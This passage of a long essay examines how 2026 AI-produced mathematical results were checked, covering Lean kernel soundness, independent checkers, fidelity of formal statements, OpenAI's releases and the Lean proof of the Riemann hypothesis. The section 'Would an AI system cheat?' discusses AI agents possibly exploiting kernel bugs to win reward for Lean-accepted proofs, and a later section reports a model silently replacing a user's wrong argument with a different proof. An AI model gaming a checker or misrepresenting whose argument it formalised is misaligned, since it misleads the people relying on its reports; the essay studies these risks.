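DeMillo and Lipton are right that certainty is out of reach. But they also say a reader must trust the language model and the translation of its argument into Lean. This is a mistake as far as the steps are concerned, because the kernel checks the finished term. If the model reasoned badly or the translation went wrong, the term fails the check or proves some other statement, so a person who has confirmed the statement does not need to trust the model. DeMillo and Lipton also treat the three papers that OpenAI withdrew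 in October as a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile, but none of them came with a Lean proof.

Their account of the Collatz affair is wrong on an important point. They write that independent checkers such as nanoda missed the error because of "shared architectural blind spots". According to the postmortem, nanoda and the official kernel had unrelated faults in different places, and nanoda made the check that the official kernel omitted. Lean4lean would have been a better example of a shared blind spot, because it inherited the official kernel's fault along with its code.

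Paulson raised a more practical doubt at the end of July. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case the checker nanoda had failed as well. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that doesn't work when the first one breaks down.

Two days later, De Moura in effect replied that the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, one of them already fixed, so a second kernel does make cheating harder. Nanoda also caught all the other mistakes that Selsam's search had found in the official kernel. This partly answers Paulson's doubt about whether a second checker can catch errors. But these mistakes were found by deliberately looking for bugs, so they do not show that a second checker has ever kept a mathematician from relying on a false theorem.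 There may have been few chances to do so, because soundness bugs were rare and hardly anyone had tried to exploit them.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". People could derive anything from one false lemma in a shared library, and the damage could spread to every proof that used the library. The danger is real in principle, but a library of stored proofs is easier to repair than the published literature. Once the developers fix a kernel, they can recheck the entire library, and con-leche can recheck Mathlib in a couple of minutes. If a lemma fails, Lean can identify the theorems that depend on it. By comparison, people took 40 years to discover that Walter's argument in the classification of finite simple groups was wrong, and no program could list the papers that relied on it.

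The regress therefore doesn't make all methods of checking equally doubtful. A referee's verdict also depends on things nobody has checked completely, including the referee's memory and attention and the papers the proof cites. To get a false theorem past several up-to-date kernels, somebody would need to find a separate fault in each, or one fault they all share. That is possible but far less likely than a tired referee missing a gap.

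### Would an AI system cheat?

The Collatz affair made people wonder whether an AI agent that could not find a proof might look for a kernel bug instead. Developers train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, whether or not those proofs are valid. Models are now good at finding bugs, and nobody reads the millions of lines they write.

Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look devious. He is well placed to know because he helps handle such reports, but he has not searched systematically, and a successful exploit hidden in a huge proof might go unnoticed for some time. The manual's advice to treat unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious is sensible, and following it takes little work for a proof of ordinary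 size.

Rechecking the largest proofs with external kernels can take much more computing. The Fermat proof, at 13 million lines, passed both comparator and nanoda, but a repository for the General Courtade–Kumar theorem already has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says that the current method of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to developments of this size. His team is working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

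## Does the formal statement say what the mathematician meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem asserts that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. On the blog Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance. Slightly simplified, it comes to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ x y z n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all". Lean accepts the definition because it is well-formed, but the statement is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would probably discover the mistake.

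Somebody looking for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would not have this protection. Lean would correctly accept *x* = *y* = *z* = 0 as a disproof of the statement above. A wrong statement is most dangerous when it makes the author's goal easier to reach, so readers should look hardest for errors of that kind.

### How much there is to read

Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof, as Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question*. Miranda adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal case, since its statement takes one line and uses only arithmetic.

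Other statements need thousands of lines, because Mathlib does not yet contain the concepts they use. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry, is an extreme example. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is also long. Axiom's version imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. In November 2026 Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

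Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. This is a strong argument, but the list could still include a group by mistake, unless the theorem also includes the claim that every group on the list is simple.

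Sometimes the Lean code does not state the theorem at all. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results, and by Buzzard's count around 38 of these files (13 per cent) do not state the main theorem of the paper. One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that these files state the main theorems, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete.

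Kallel and El Louadi measured how much text people would have to read in an earlier release. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with complete Lean proofs, and put the statements in separate files for people to check. The statements take up 55.6 kilobytes and the proofs 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much. The statement file for the disputed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture has 223 lines, which a reader with the right expertise could read in an afternoon.

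The twelve statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, which support 38 theorem statements. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term. Two of the files need only three definitions each, while one about spherical codes has 60. The Connes file has 22, and Kallel and El Louadi expect that a specialist who also reads Lean fluently would need days to certify them. OpenAI describes the release as "agent-reviewed" in its records, so an AI system seems to have reviewed it, although a person may have read the statements without recording it.

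### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways a formal statement can differ from the intended one. They offer the list as a guide for readers, and most of the examples are points to check rather than known errors.

| Mismatch | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of quantifiers | "Every packing has its own constant" replaces "one constant works for every packing" | Kepler conjecture |
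| Reformulated target | The authors formalise a more convenient statement and argue informally that it is enough | Kepler conjecture: density in a finite region instead of a limit |
| Local definitions | The file defines a standard notion afresh instead of using the library's version | The 218 definitions of August 2026 |
| Restricted domain | The statement covers fewer objects than the author intended | "Property (T)" in the Connes file |
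| Hypothesis met by construction | The proof shows that an object meets a formal condition, but people doubt whether the argument fits the object | The Connes dispute |
| Encoding | A result about computation depends on how the file models a computer | A hardness result with its own Turing machines |

The first two examples come from Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. As Kallel and El Louadi report, Scharf pointed out in 2017 that Hales bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* can depend on the packing. They say the intended statement needs a single constant for all packings.

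The mismatch is less serious than that suggests. For any one packing, *c* stays fixed as *r* grows, so *c*/*r* shrinks towards 0. The density of the whole packing therefore cannot exceed π/√18, or about 0.74, as the Kepler conjecture asserts. A single constant for all packings would also give a radius beyond which no packing exceeds the bound by more than, say, 0.01. The theorem Hales proved implies the usual conjecture, but a person has to supply the last step, from finite balls to all of space.

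The restricted domain in the Connes file is harder to assess. Property (T) is a kind of rigidity that some groups have. Its definition involves all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which are versions of ordinary space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the Connes file considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Leaving out other Hilbert spaces makes the property easier to satisfy, so an error here would make the counterexample easier to prove.

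Kallel and El Louadi leave this point to experts. For a countable group, such as those in OpenAI's construction, a short argument suggests that the restriction is harmless. Suppose an action in a larger universe showed that the group lacks property (T). The vectors needed to show this, together with their images under the group, generate a smaller space on which the action still shows the failure. Because the group is countable, that space has a copy in the lowest universe, so the group would also lack property (T) under the restricted definition.

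### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group's von Neumann algebra is, roughly, a system of infinite matrices built from the group. Different groups can have the same von Neumann algebra. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form a group under addition modulo 4. They form a different group if they are added in binary without carrying, because every number added to itself then gives 0. Both groups have the same von Neumann algebra, which consists of four copies of the complex numbers.

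Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that the algebra completely determines the group if the group has property (T) and infinite conjugacy classes (ICC). ICC means that, for every element *g* except the identity, infinitely many different elements have the form *hgh*⁻¹.

OpenAI's model found infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra. Zhou (2026) explains the construction in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. Each group combines an abelian group, in which the order of multiplication does not matter, with a second group that acts on it. In the basic pair, one of the abelian groups has elements of order four, like the number 1 in addition modulo 4, and the other has none. The acting group has no elements of finite order except the identity, so one combined group has elements of order four and the other still has none. Their algebras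 are still the same, because each algebra depends only on how the second group acts on a certain probability space, and the two actions match.

The critique that appeared within a day of the announcement was about the ICC condition. Kallel and El Louadi found that the Lean statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. By their account, critics doubted whether the lemmas used to establish the condition apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a fidelity problem that a reader cannot resolve from the statement alone.

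That seems wrong. The theorem is that groups with certain properties exist, and the proof constructs them. If a lemma did not apply to these groups, the kernel would reject the step that used it. A critic therefore has to find either a bad definition in the file or a fault in the kernel, and neither requires tracing the construction through the code.

One critique appears to rest on such a trace. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted its abstract in September. According to the abstract, the critic followed the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, found two separate failures, and formalised both in Lean with no errors and no `sorry`. But unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, there cannot be valid Lean proofs both that certain groups meet a condition and that the same groups fail it. If both sets of files compile and the kernel is not at fault, they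 must be about different groups or different conditions. Somebody has to read the critic's statements as carefully as OpenAI's to find out which.

By late August, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it means. The case against the conjecture has since become stronger, because Zhou constructed two further groups that refute it and used a different method to tell them apart. Zhou had a draft of the proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the construction, but Zhou reorganised and checked the argument, and thanks several mathematicians for comments and one for a careful reading. The proof is an ordinary informal one, so it does not depend on the 22 definitions in OpenAI's file.

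Zhou also treats OpenAI's construction as valid, as does MathWorld, an online mathematical encyclopedia. According to MathWorld, OpenAI's infinite family also settles a related question by showing that infinitely many such groups can share an algebra. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to regard Connes's original conjecture as disproved. Zhou's result leaves open a narrower version of the conjecture, about groups called higher-rank lattices.

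### Can software check the meaning?

Kallel and El Louadi base their claim that software can never take over this check on a 1988 article by the philosopher James Fetzer. Writing about computer programs, Fetzer argued that formal verification establishes relations between formal objects, so it cannot show that a formal object matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical machine. In mathematics, the thing outside the system is the question that mathematicians have in mind.

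A program cannot by itself check whether a formal statement S captures an informal question Q, because it can only compare formal objects. It could prove that S is equivalent to S′, another formal version of Q, but someone would still have to check that S′ captures Q. Adding a third version would raise the same problem, so at some point a person has to judge that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

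This argument shows that some human judgement has to remain, but not how much. Kallel and El Louadi also expect the effort of checking each statement to stay roughly constant, but that does not follow, because much of the work on one statement can be reused for the next.

Certifying the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took only a day because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement in a file that imports nothing else, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the check were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the definitions.

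That did not prevent a public dispute. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) reports that one critic still insisted after the certification that the code does not prove the hypothesis, and that accounts with large followings repeated the claim. But anyone who doubted the statement could look at a definition that number theorists had already examined, instead of assessing 22 new ones. A shared library also concentrates risk, because a mistaken definition in Mathlib would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

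Proving that two versions of a statement are equivalent also makes an error less likely. People usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, but can also use the series 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which has the same zeros wherever the real part of *s* lies strictly between 0 and 1. A slip in only one version would almost certainly make a Lean proof of their equivalence fail. The method cannot catch a misunderstanding that both versions share. For example, two definitions of "even", one using doubling and the other using remainders, could be equivalent and both leave out the negative numbers.

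People can also test a definition on cases where they know the answer. If a typing slip made "even" mean "a multiple of three", Lean would reject any proof that 4 is even. Trying 0 exposes the mistake in the Fermat statement. For a sporadic group, a natural test is to prove that it has the right number of elements. A definition can pass all these tests and still be wrong in other cases, but each test rules out some errors, and a reader can see exactly what it covers.

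In the best-documented case, language models were poor judges of whether formal statements matched the originals. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for fidelity. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who read the results. Meta's paper reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a reader could not find an accurate one. Another reader concluded that, in an algebraic geometry book, the system had proved only results that were already in Mathlib.

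The project failed in spring, and newer models are probably better at this work. They can also help in a way that requires less trust, by pointing to specific differences that a person can confirm, as GPT-6 Astra did with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

### A true theorem can have a wrong proof

A mathematician who publishes a paper together with a Lean proof claims that the theorem is true and that the argument in the paper proves it. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true. It may establish nothing about the paper's argument, because it can use a different one.

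Bastounis and colleagues give a small example, the theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and then declares both factors nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. At *x* = 0 the product is −1, whereas *p*(0) = 1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1.

The theorem is still true, because the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* is at least −1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof, the model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

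The model did what the task rewarded. A system that revises its code until Lean accepts it doesn't have to preserve the original argument, and has to replace a wrong one. Bastounis and colleagues also gave the model a correct proof about matrices, and it returned a different correct proof. Such substitutions are harmless and often useful for somebody who wants to know whether the theorem is true. They are a problem for a student who wants feedback on an argument, or for a mathematician who plans to reuse the method.

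The same thing happened in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the equation *N*φ = *F* on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined), where *F* is known, φ is unknown, and *N* takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of φ in terms of the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The corresponding theorem in Lean uses *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*, so it is weaker.

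The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Each writes *F* and φ as sums of waves, where the frequency *k* is a pair of whole numbers. Up to constant factors, the estimates are as follows:

- Solving for φ multiplies the coefficient of each wave by at most |*k*|.
- Taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by at most |*k*|ᵐ.
- If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients are no larger than 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴.

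Multiplying these together gives terms no larger than 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions the sum of such terms is finite because the exponent is greater than 2, and this proves the bound in the paper. The Lean proof assumes that *F* has one more derivative than this argument needs, which gives terms of size 1/|*k*|⁴. Their sum is also finite.

The calculation works, and Lean reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound, so this mismatch doesn't suggest that the paper's lemma is wrong. But Lean has not checked the bound with *m* + 4 derivatives, so a mathematician who cites it has to rely on the paper's written proof. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different bound and doesn't use a theorem that the paper cites. When asked to look for discrepancies, GPT-6 Astra described each one in under four minutes.

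Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's prose proof contains an error. They conclude that the prose needs the same peer review as any other paper. That is reasonable, although a referee who knows the theorem is true can concentrate on whether the written argument works. To get more from Lean, whoever writes a proof would have to formalise each lemma as written and show readers which part of the code corresponds to it.

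### Definitions that may refer to nothing

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts from a definition that may not define anything. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial equation in *n* and other unknowns, and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is trivial if *N* exists, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such *N*, so *r* is undefined and the remark doesn't refer to any number.

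Lean can hide this problem. For example, the equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so *N* does not exist. Lean's library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function will set *N* = 0 and *r* = 1 without warning, and Lean will accept the proof of the remark. Library authors choose such default values because they make proofs easier to write, but a reader who does not know about them can misread a statement.

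The theorem covers all polynomials with integer coefficients in *n* and at least nine other unknowns. No algorithm can decide, for every such polynomial, whether *N* exists, even with the help of an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions of the same type to get even harder problems, with no upper limit within the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems. They summarise the result by saying that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

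The summary depends on the strong assumption that the translator can handle every text of this kind, always either giving a faithful translation or correctly reporting that none is possible. A mathematician could not meet that standard either. Given such a definition, a careful translator would report that it could not tell whether *N* exists, or would add the existence of *N* to the theorem as an explicit assumption. The result rules out a perfect translator, but it does not show that ordinary theorems are hard to translate or that people cannot check the translations.

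It also does not cast doubt on theorems that Lean has already checked. Whether a program could translate every textbook does not affect whether a particular formal proof is valid, or whether a reader can understand the statement it proves. A reader still has to confirm that the Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem describes the intended equations and the intended kind of blow-up, but can do so without settling whether *N* exists for any polynomial.

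## How were the large AI results of 2026 checked?

People checking the best-known results of 2026 had very different things to read. OpenAI announced a short informal proof in May and released 722 papers in October. On 20 November Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft of another proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The table shows where the four cases stood in November.

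| Case | What came out | Who checked what | Time taken | Established | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | A short informal proof | OpenAI staff, then outside specialists, read the argument | Probably at least 11 days, before the announcement | The conjecture is false | Outside evidence of how the model found the proof |
| OpenAI's papers, October | 722 papers, under half with Lean code | Volunteers read some papers; Lean covers some theorems | Unfinished | Differs from paper to paper | A systematic check of the whole release |
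| Riemann hypothesis, November | About 17 million lines of Lean | Dozens of people compiled the code; several kernels checked it | About a day | The hypothesis is true | A complete proof that people can follow |
| Masullo's draft, November | 940 pages of prose | One specialist read it for months; others used AI models for hours | Unfinished | Nothing yet | Repairs to the argument |

### The unit distance proof

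In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid as the unit. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore gives about 8*n* pairs at distance 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, and the best choice gives roughly *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

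On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs one unit apart, for some fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many *n*. The grid points in Erdős's construction correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more factors. The extra factors produce more numbers of length 1, and so more unit-distance pairs. Two other quantities could cancel this gain, but a theorem from the 1960s shows that there are number systems in which they stay small enough.

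According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. OpenAI also privately approached outside mathematicians, nine of whom published *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) on the day of the announcement. The paper contains a digested proof, meaning one that people have reworked until they can follow it and relate it to known ideas.

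Kallel and El Louadi write that five mathematicians did this within a day. Leaving aside the number of authors, this makes the check sound faster than it was. The paper's bibliography lists a web page consulted on 9 May, which suggests that the work was under way at least 11 days before the announcement.

The nine authors did not each check the proof independently. Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail, and commented instead on what the result shows about AI.

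The outside mathematicians checked the proof and improved it. The model's proof used many primes and a delicate balance between two quantities. Will Sawin saw that one prime is enough, and the published proof works through an example with the prime 101. The exponent in that example exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. According to OpenAI, a later refinement by Sawin raises the excess to 0.014. The group also traced the main ideas to earlier work in number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, was concerned that the model's paper had not properly cited closely related work.

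The proof was short, which helped people check it. Victor Wang, another author, noted that a complete argument fits in a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been somewhat longer.

These readers could vouch for the theorem, but not for OpenAI's account of how the model found it. The model produced the proof in one attempt, according to Alon and colleagues, and people then used OpenAI's tool Codex to improve the exposition. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the model's train of thought. This doesn't weaken the disproof, but the claim that the model worked without human help depends on OpenAI's own account.

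### The 722 papers of October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers in seventeen branches of mathematics. Reports of the release give different figures because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 372 | Open problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved fully or partly | DeMillo and Lipton |
| 377 | Results, as counted by *Quanta Magazine* | Torres |
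| About 45% | Share of the 722 papers that came with some Lean code, or about 325 papers | Xena |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | Xena |
| About 252 | Those of the 290 whose Lean code states the paper's main theorem | Xena |
| 162 | Papers that OpenAI described as machine-verified | DeMillo and Lipton |

There are about twice as many papers as problems, so many problems probably have more than one paper. The figure of 162 may count problems rather than papers, since it is 44 per cent of 372, almost the same as the share of papers with Lean code. OpenAI may instead have counted only papers whose Lean proofs were complete.

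None of these figures is the number of problems settled. The totals of 372 and 377 count claims, and the first includes partial solutions. The best candidates for settled problems are the roughly 252 theorems whose Lean code states the main result. When Buzzard wrote about them on 12 November, many had yet to undergo some of his four tests.

The other papers, about 397 of them, came with no Lean code, so readers had to follow the arguments themselves. Journal editors consider eight to ten hours average for refereeing a paper. At that rate, refereeing all of these once would take between 3,200 and 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. DeMillo and Lipton object that the company expects mathematicians to do this work unpaid, and accuse it of releasing hundreds of results without having people meaningfully examine any of them. Their objection is strongest for the papers without Lean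 code, because readers cannot rely on Lean's kernel to check the steps.

A single mistake may have caused all three retractions, since Buzzard attributes them to "a sign error", in the singular. If so, one error can affect several papers in the release, and a reader who finds an error in one has reason to check related papers for it.

Including the 14 proofs that needed repairs in the first four days, at least 17 had known faults, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the papers. The true number could be close to 17 if people have read most of the papers carefully, or much higher if they have read only the most interesting ones.

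### The Riemann hypothesis

IANS (2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean. He explained that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read that much, so the checking had to start with the code.

Torres summarises *Quanta*'s account of the first hours. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. People compiled it again with independent versions of Lean, in case one version had a bug. A comparison program then began checking that nobody had changed a key definition to make the statement trivially true.

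Sutherland put the chance of an error at about zero while that comparison was still running, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news report. He already knew that the kernel had accepted the proof and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The comparison still mattered because a kernel will also accept a valid proof of an altered statement.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November, about a day after its release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had obtained the same export file, which lists the definitions and proofs in a form that the checkers can read. The checkers therefore all examined the same proof. Because an export file cannot run commands, any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

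The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which makes the same claim about a family of functions that describe, for example, the primes leaving remainder 1 on division by 4. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, covers both. On his project's website Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, displays the five final theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they state the two hypotheses. He had also searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and completed four checks by 21 November:

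- All 175,187 modules (the separate files of the proof) compiled.
- The five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel accepted every module when Rubinstein replayed them through it.
- The independent kernel nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations, meaning definitions and theorems, on which the five theorems depend.

Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose model helped find the proof. This would be a serious weakness if his report were the only evidence, but Sutherland and several others reached the same verdict separately. Rubinstein also published his scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the work.

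Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post, reports that some critics objected that definitions in the middle of the library were vacuous, meaning that they described nothing. Even if the critics were right, the result would stand, because the final statement uses Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step leading to it.

### Attempts to explain the Riemann proof

Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, posting a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide covers only the original Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates, which it proves from published theorems.

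The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It works through the simplest case in full but proves none of the hypotheses outright. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress and lists what remains to be written. For now, somebody who reads all 265 pages will know how the end of the proof fits together but will still depend on Lean for the central step.

Other people have shortened the formal proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines for readers and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact edition is less than 1/200 the length of the original. It proves the same five theorems with identical statements, so nobody had to check the statements again.

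Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day. All 794 modules compiled, and six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run. The university's computers did not permit the sandbox that normally isolates the code, but Sutherland ran the check with a sandbox and got the same result.

At 40 lines to a page, even the compact edition would fill about 1,900 pages, and a short formal proof can still be hard to understand. But the speed of the reduction suggests that much of the original's length came from how Claude and Alpöge produced it rather than from the argument. On 20 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. He may still be right, because the proof uses so much modern number theory that few people know all of it.

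### Masullo's draft

Masullo had worked on his proof for 12 years, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that the proof was "so far looking good" and that he had great faith in Conrad's judgement. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and to show it to enough experts before announcing it. Alpöge's release disrupted that plan, so Vakil posted the draft as it was and asked people to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

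凤凰网 outlines the argument. The draft starts from a formula by André Weil that has the prime numbers on one side and the zeros of the zeta function on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes turned it into a different kind of formula, which worked for only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo extends Connes's version to all primes by cutting a large mathematical object into pieces and arguing that the pieces contribute nothing beyond a part Connes had already calculated.

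The last step changes how the proof measures the distance between functions. Masullo chooses a measure so coarse that only zeros inside a vertical strip can affect the formula, then makes the strip arbitrarily narrow. If this works, no zero lies to the right of the line where the real part is ½. A symmetry of the function would then exclude zeros to the left, which would prove the hypothesis. It would be natural for a referee to check this step first because it is so powerful.

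Conrad may have already known about the problems that readers using AI models reported within about eight hours. He and Masullo knew of scattered gaps and had hoped to spend another year repairing them, according to another 凤凰网 report, *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). The models may have found the same gaps, or more serious ones. A fair comparison between Conrad and these readers would need a list of the problems he knew about before the draft appeared.

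The draft is not yet an accepted proof. Vakil had posted it as a proposed proof and, according to IANS, thinks the problems must be resolved before anyone can accept it. Number 10 quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript is "undergoing major revision". By 25 November the author considered it far from ready, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge's theorem shows that Masullo's conclusion is true for the zeta function and Dirichlet *L*-functions, but it does not repair Masullo's argument. Masullo's draft covers a wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof. If he can repair the argument, it will give a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps a stronger theorem.

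### What made some results quicker to check

The longest proof was checked the fastest because computers checked its steps. A person has to follow every page of Masullo's draft, and the later pages are of little use if an earlier step fails. Length matters a great deal for an informal proof, as Wang suggested about the unit distance argument.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast the quick acceptance of the unit distance proof with the long dispute over one of OpenAI's Lean-checked results from August. They attribute the difference to specialists having digested the first proof but not the August one. The Riemann case suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Nobody had digested that proof when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, but its statement used definitions that number theorists had already examined. In both cases of quick acceptance, people had little text to judge,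 just a few pages of argument in May and a familiar statement in November.

Finding people to check a result also takes time. OpenAI approached specialists about a single result in May, but in October it published hundreds of papers at once, which had to compete for readers. The Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers with powerful computers within hours, but an ordinary lemma will not.

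These cases cannot show how often AI proofs are wrong. They are famous, and famous results receive unusually thorough checks. Companies also choose which results to announce. Wood warned in the unit distance paper that one success does not show how many times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. Nor do three successes and one unfinished draft mean a failure rate of 25 per cent. The draft is the only case without an AI author, and the October release contains hundreds of results rather than one.

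The October release could provide a useful estimate of the error rate, because it has a fixed number of papers. Experts would have to check a random sample, all equally carefully, and count the papers with errors. If 5 papers in a sample of 100 were wrong, the true rate for the release would probably lie between about 2 and 11 per cent. Checking 100 papers, with two referees per paper and nine hours for each reading, would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The result would apply only to that release, since newer models may make fewer mistakes, but it would be much better evidence than a count of retractions.

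## Is a theorem known if nobody understands its proof?

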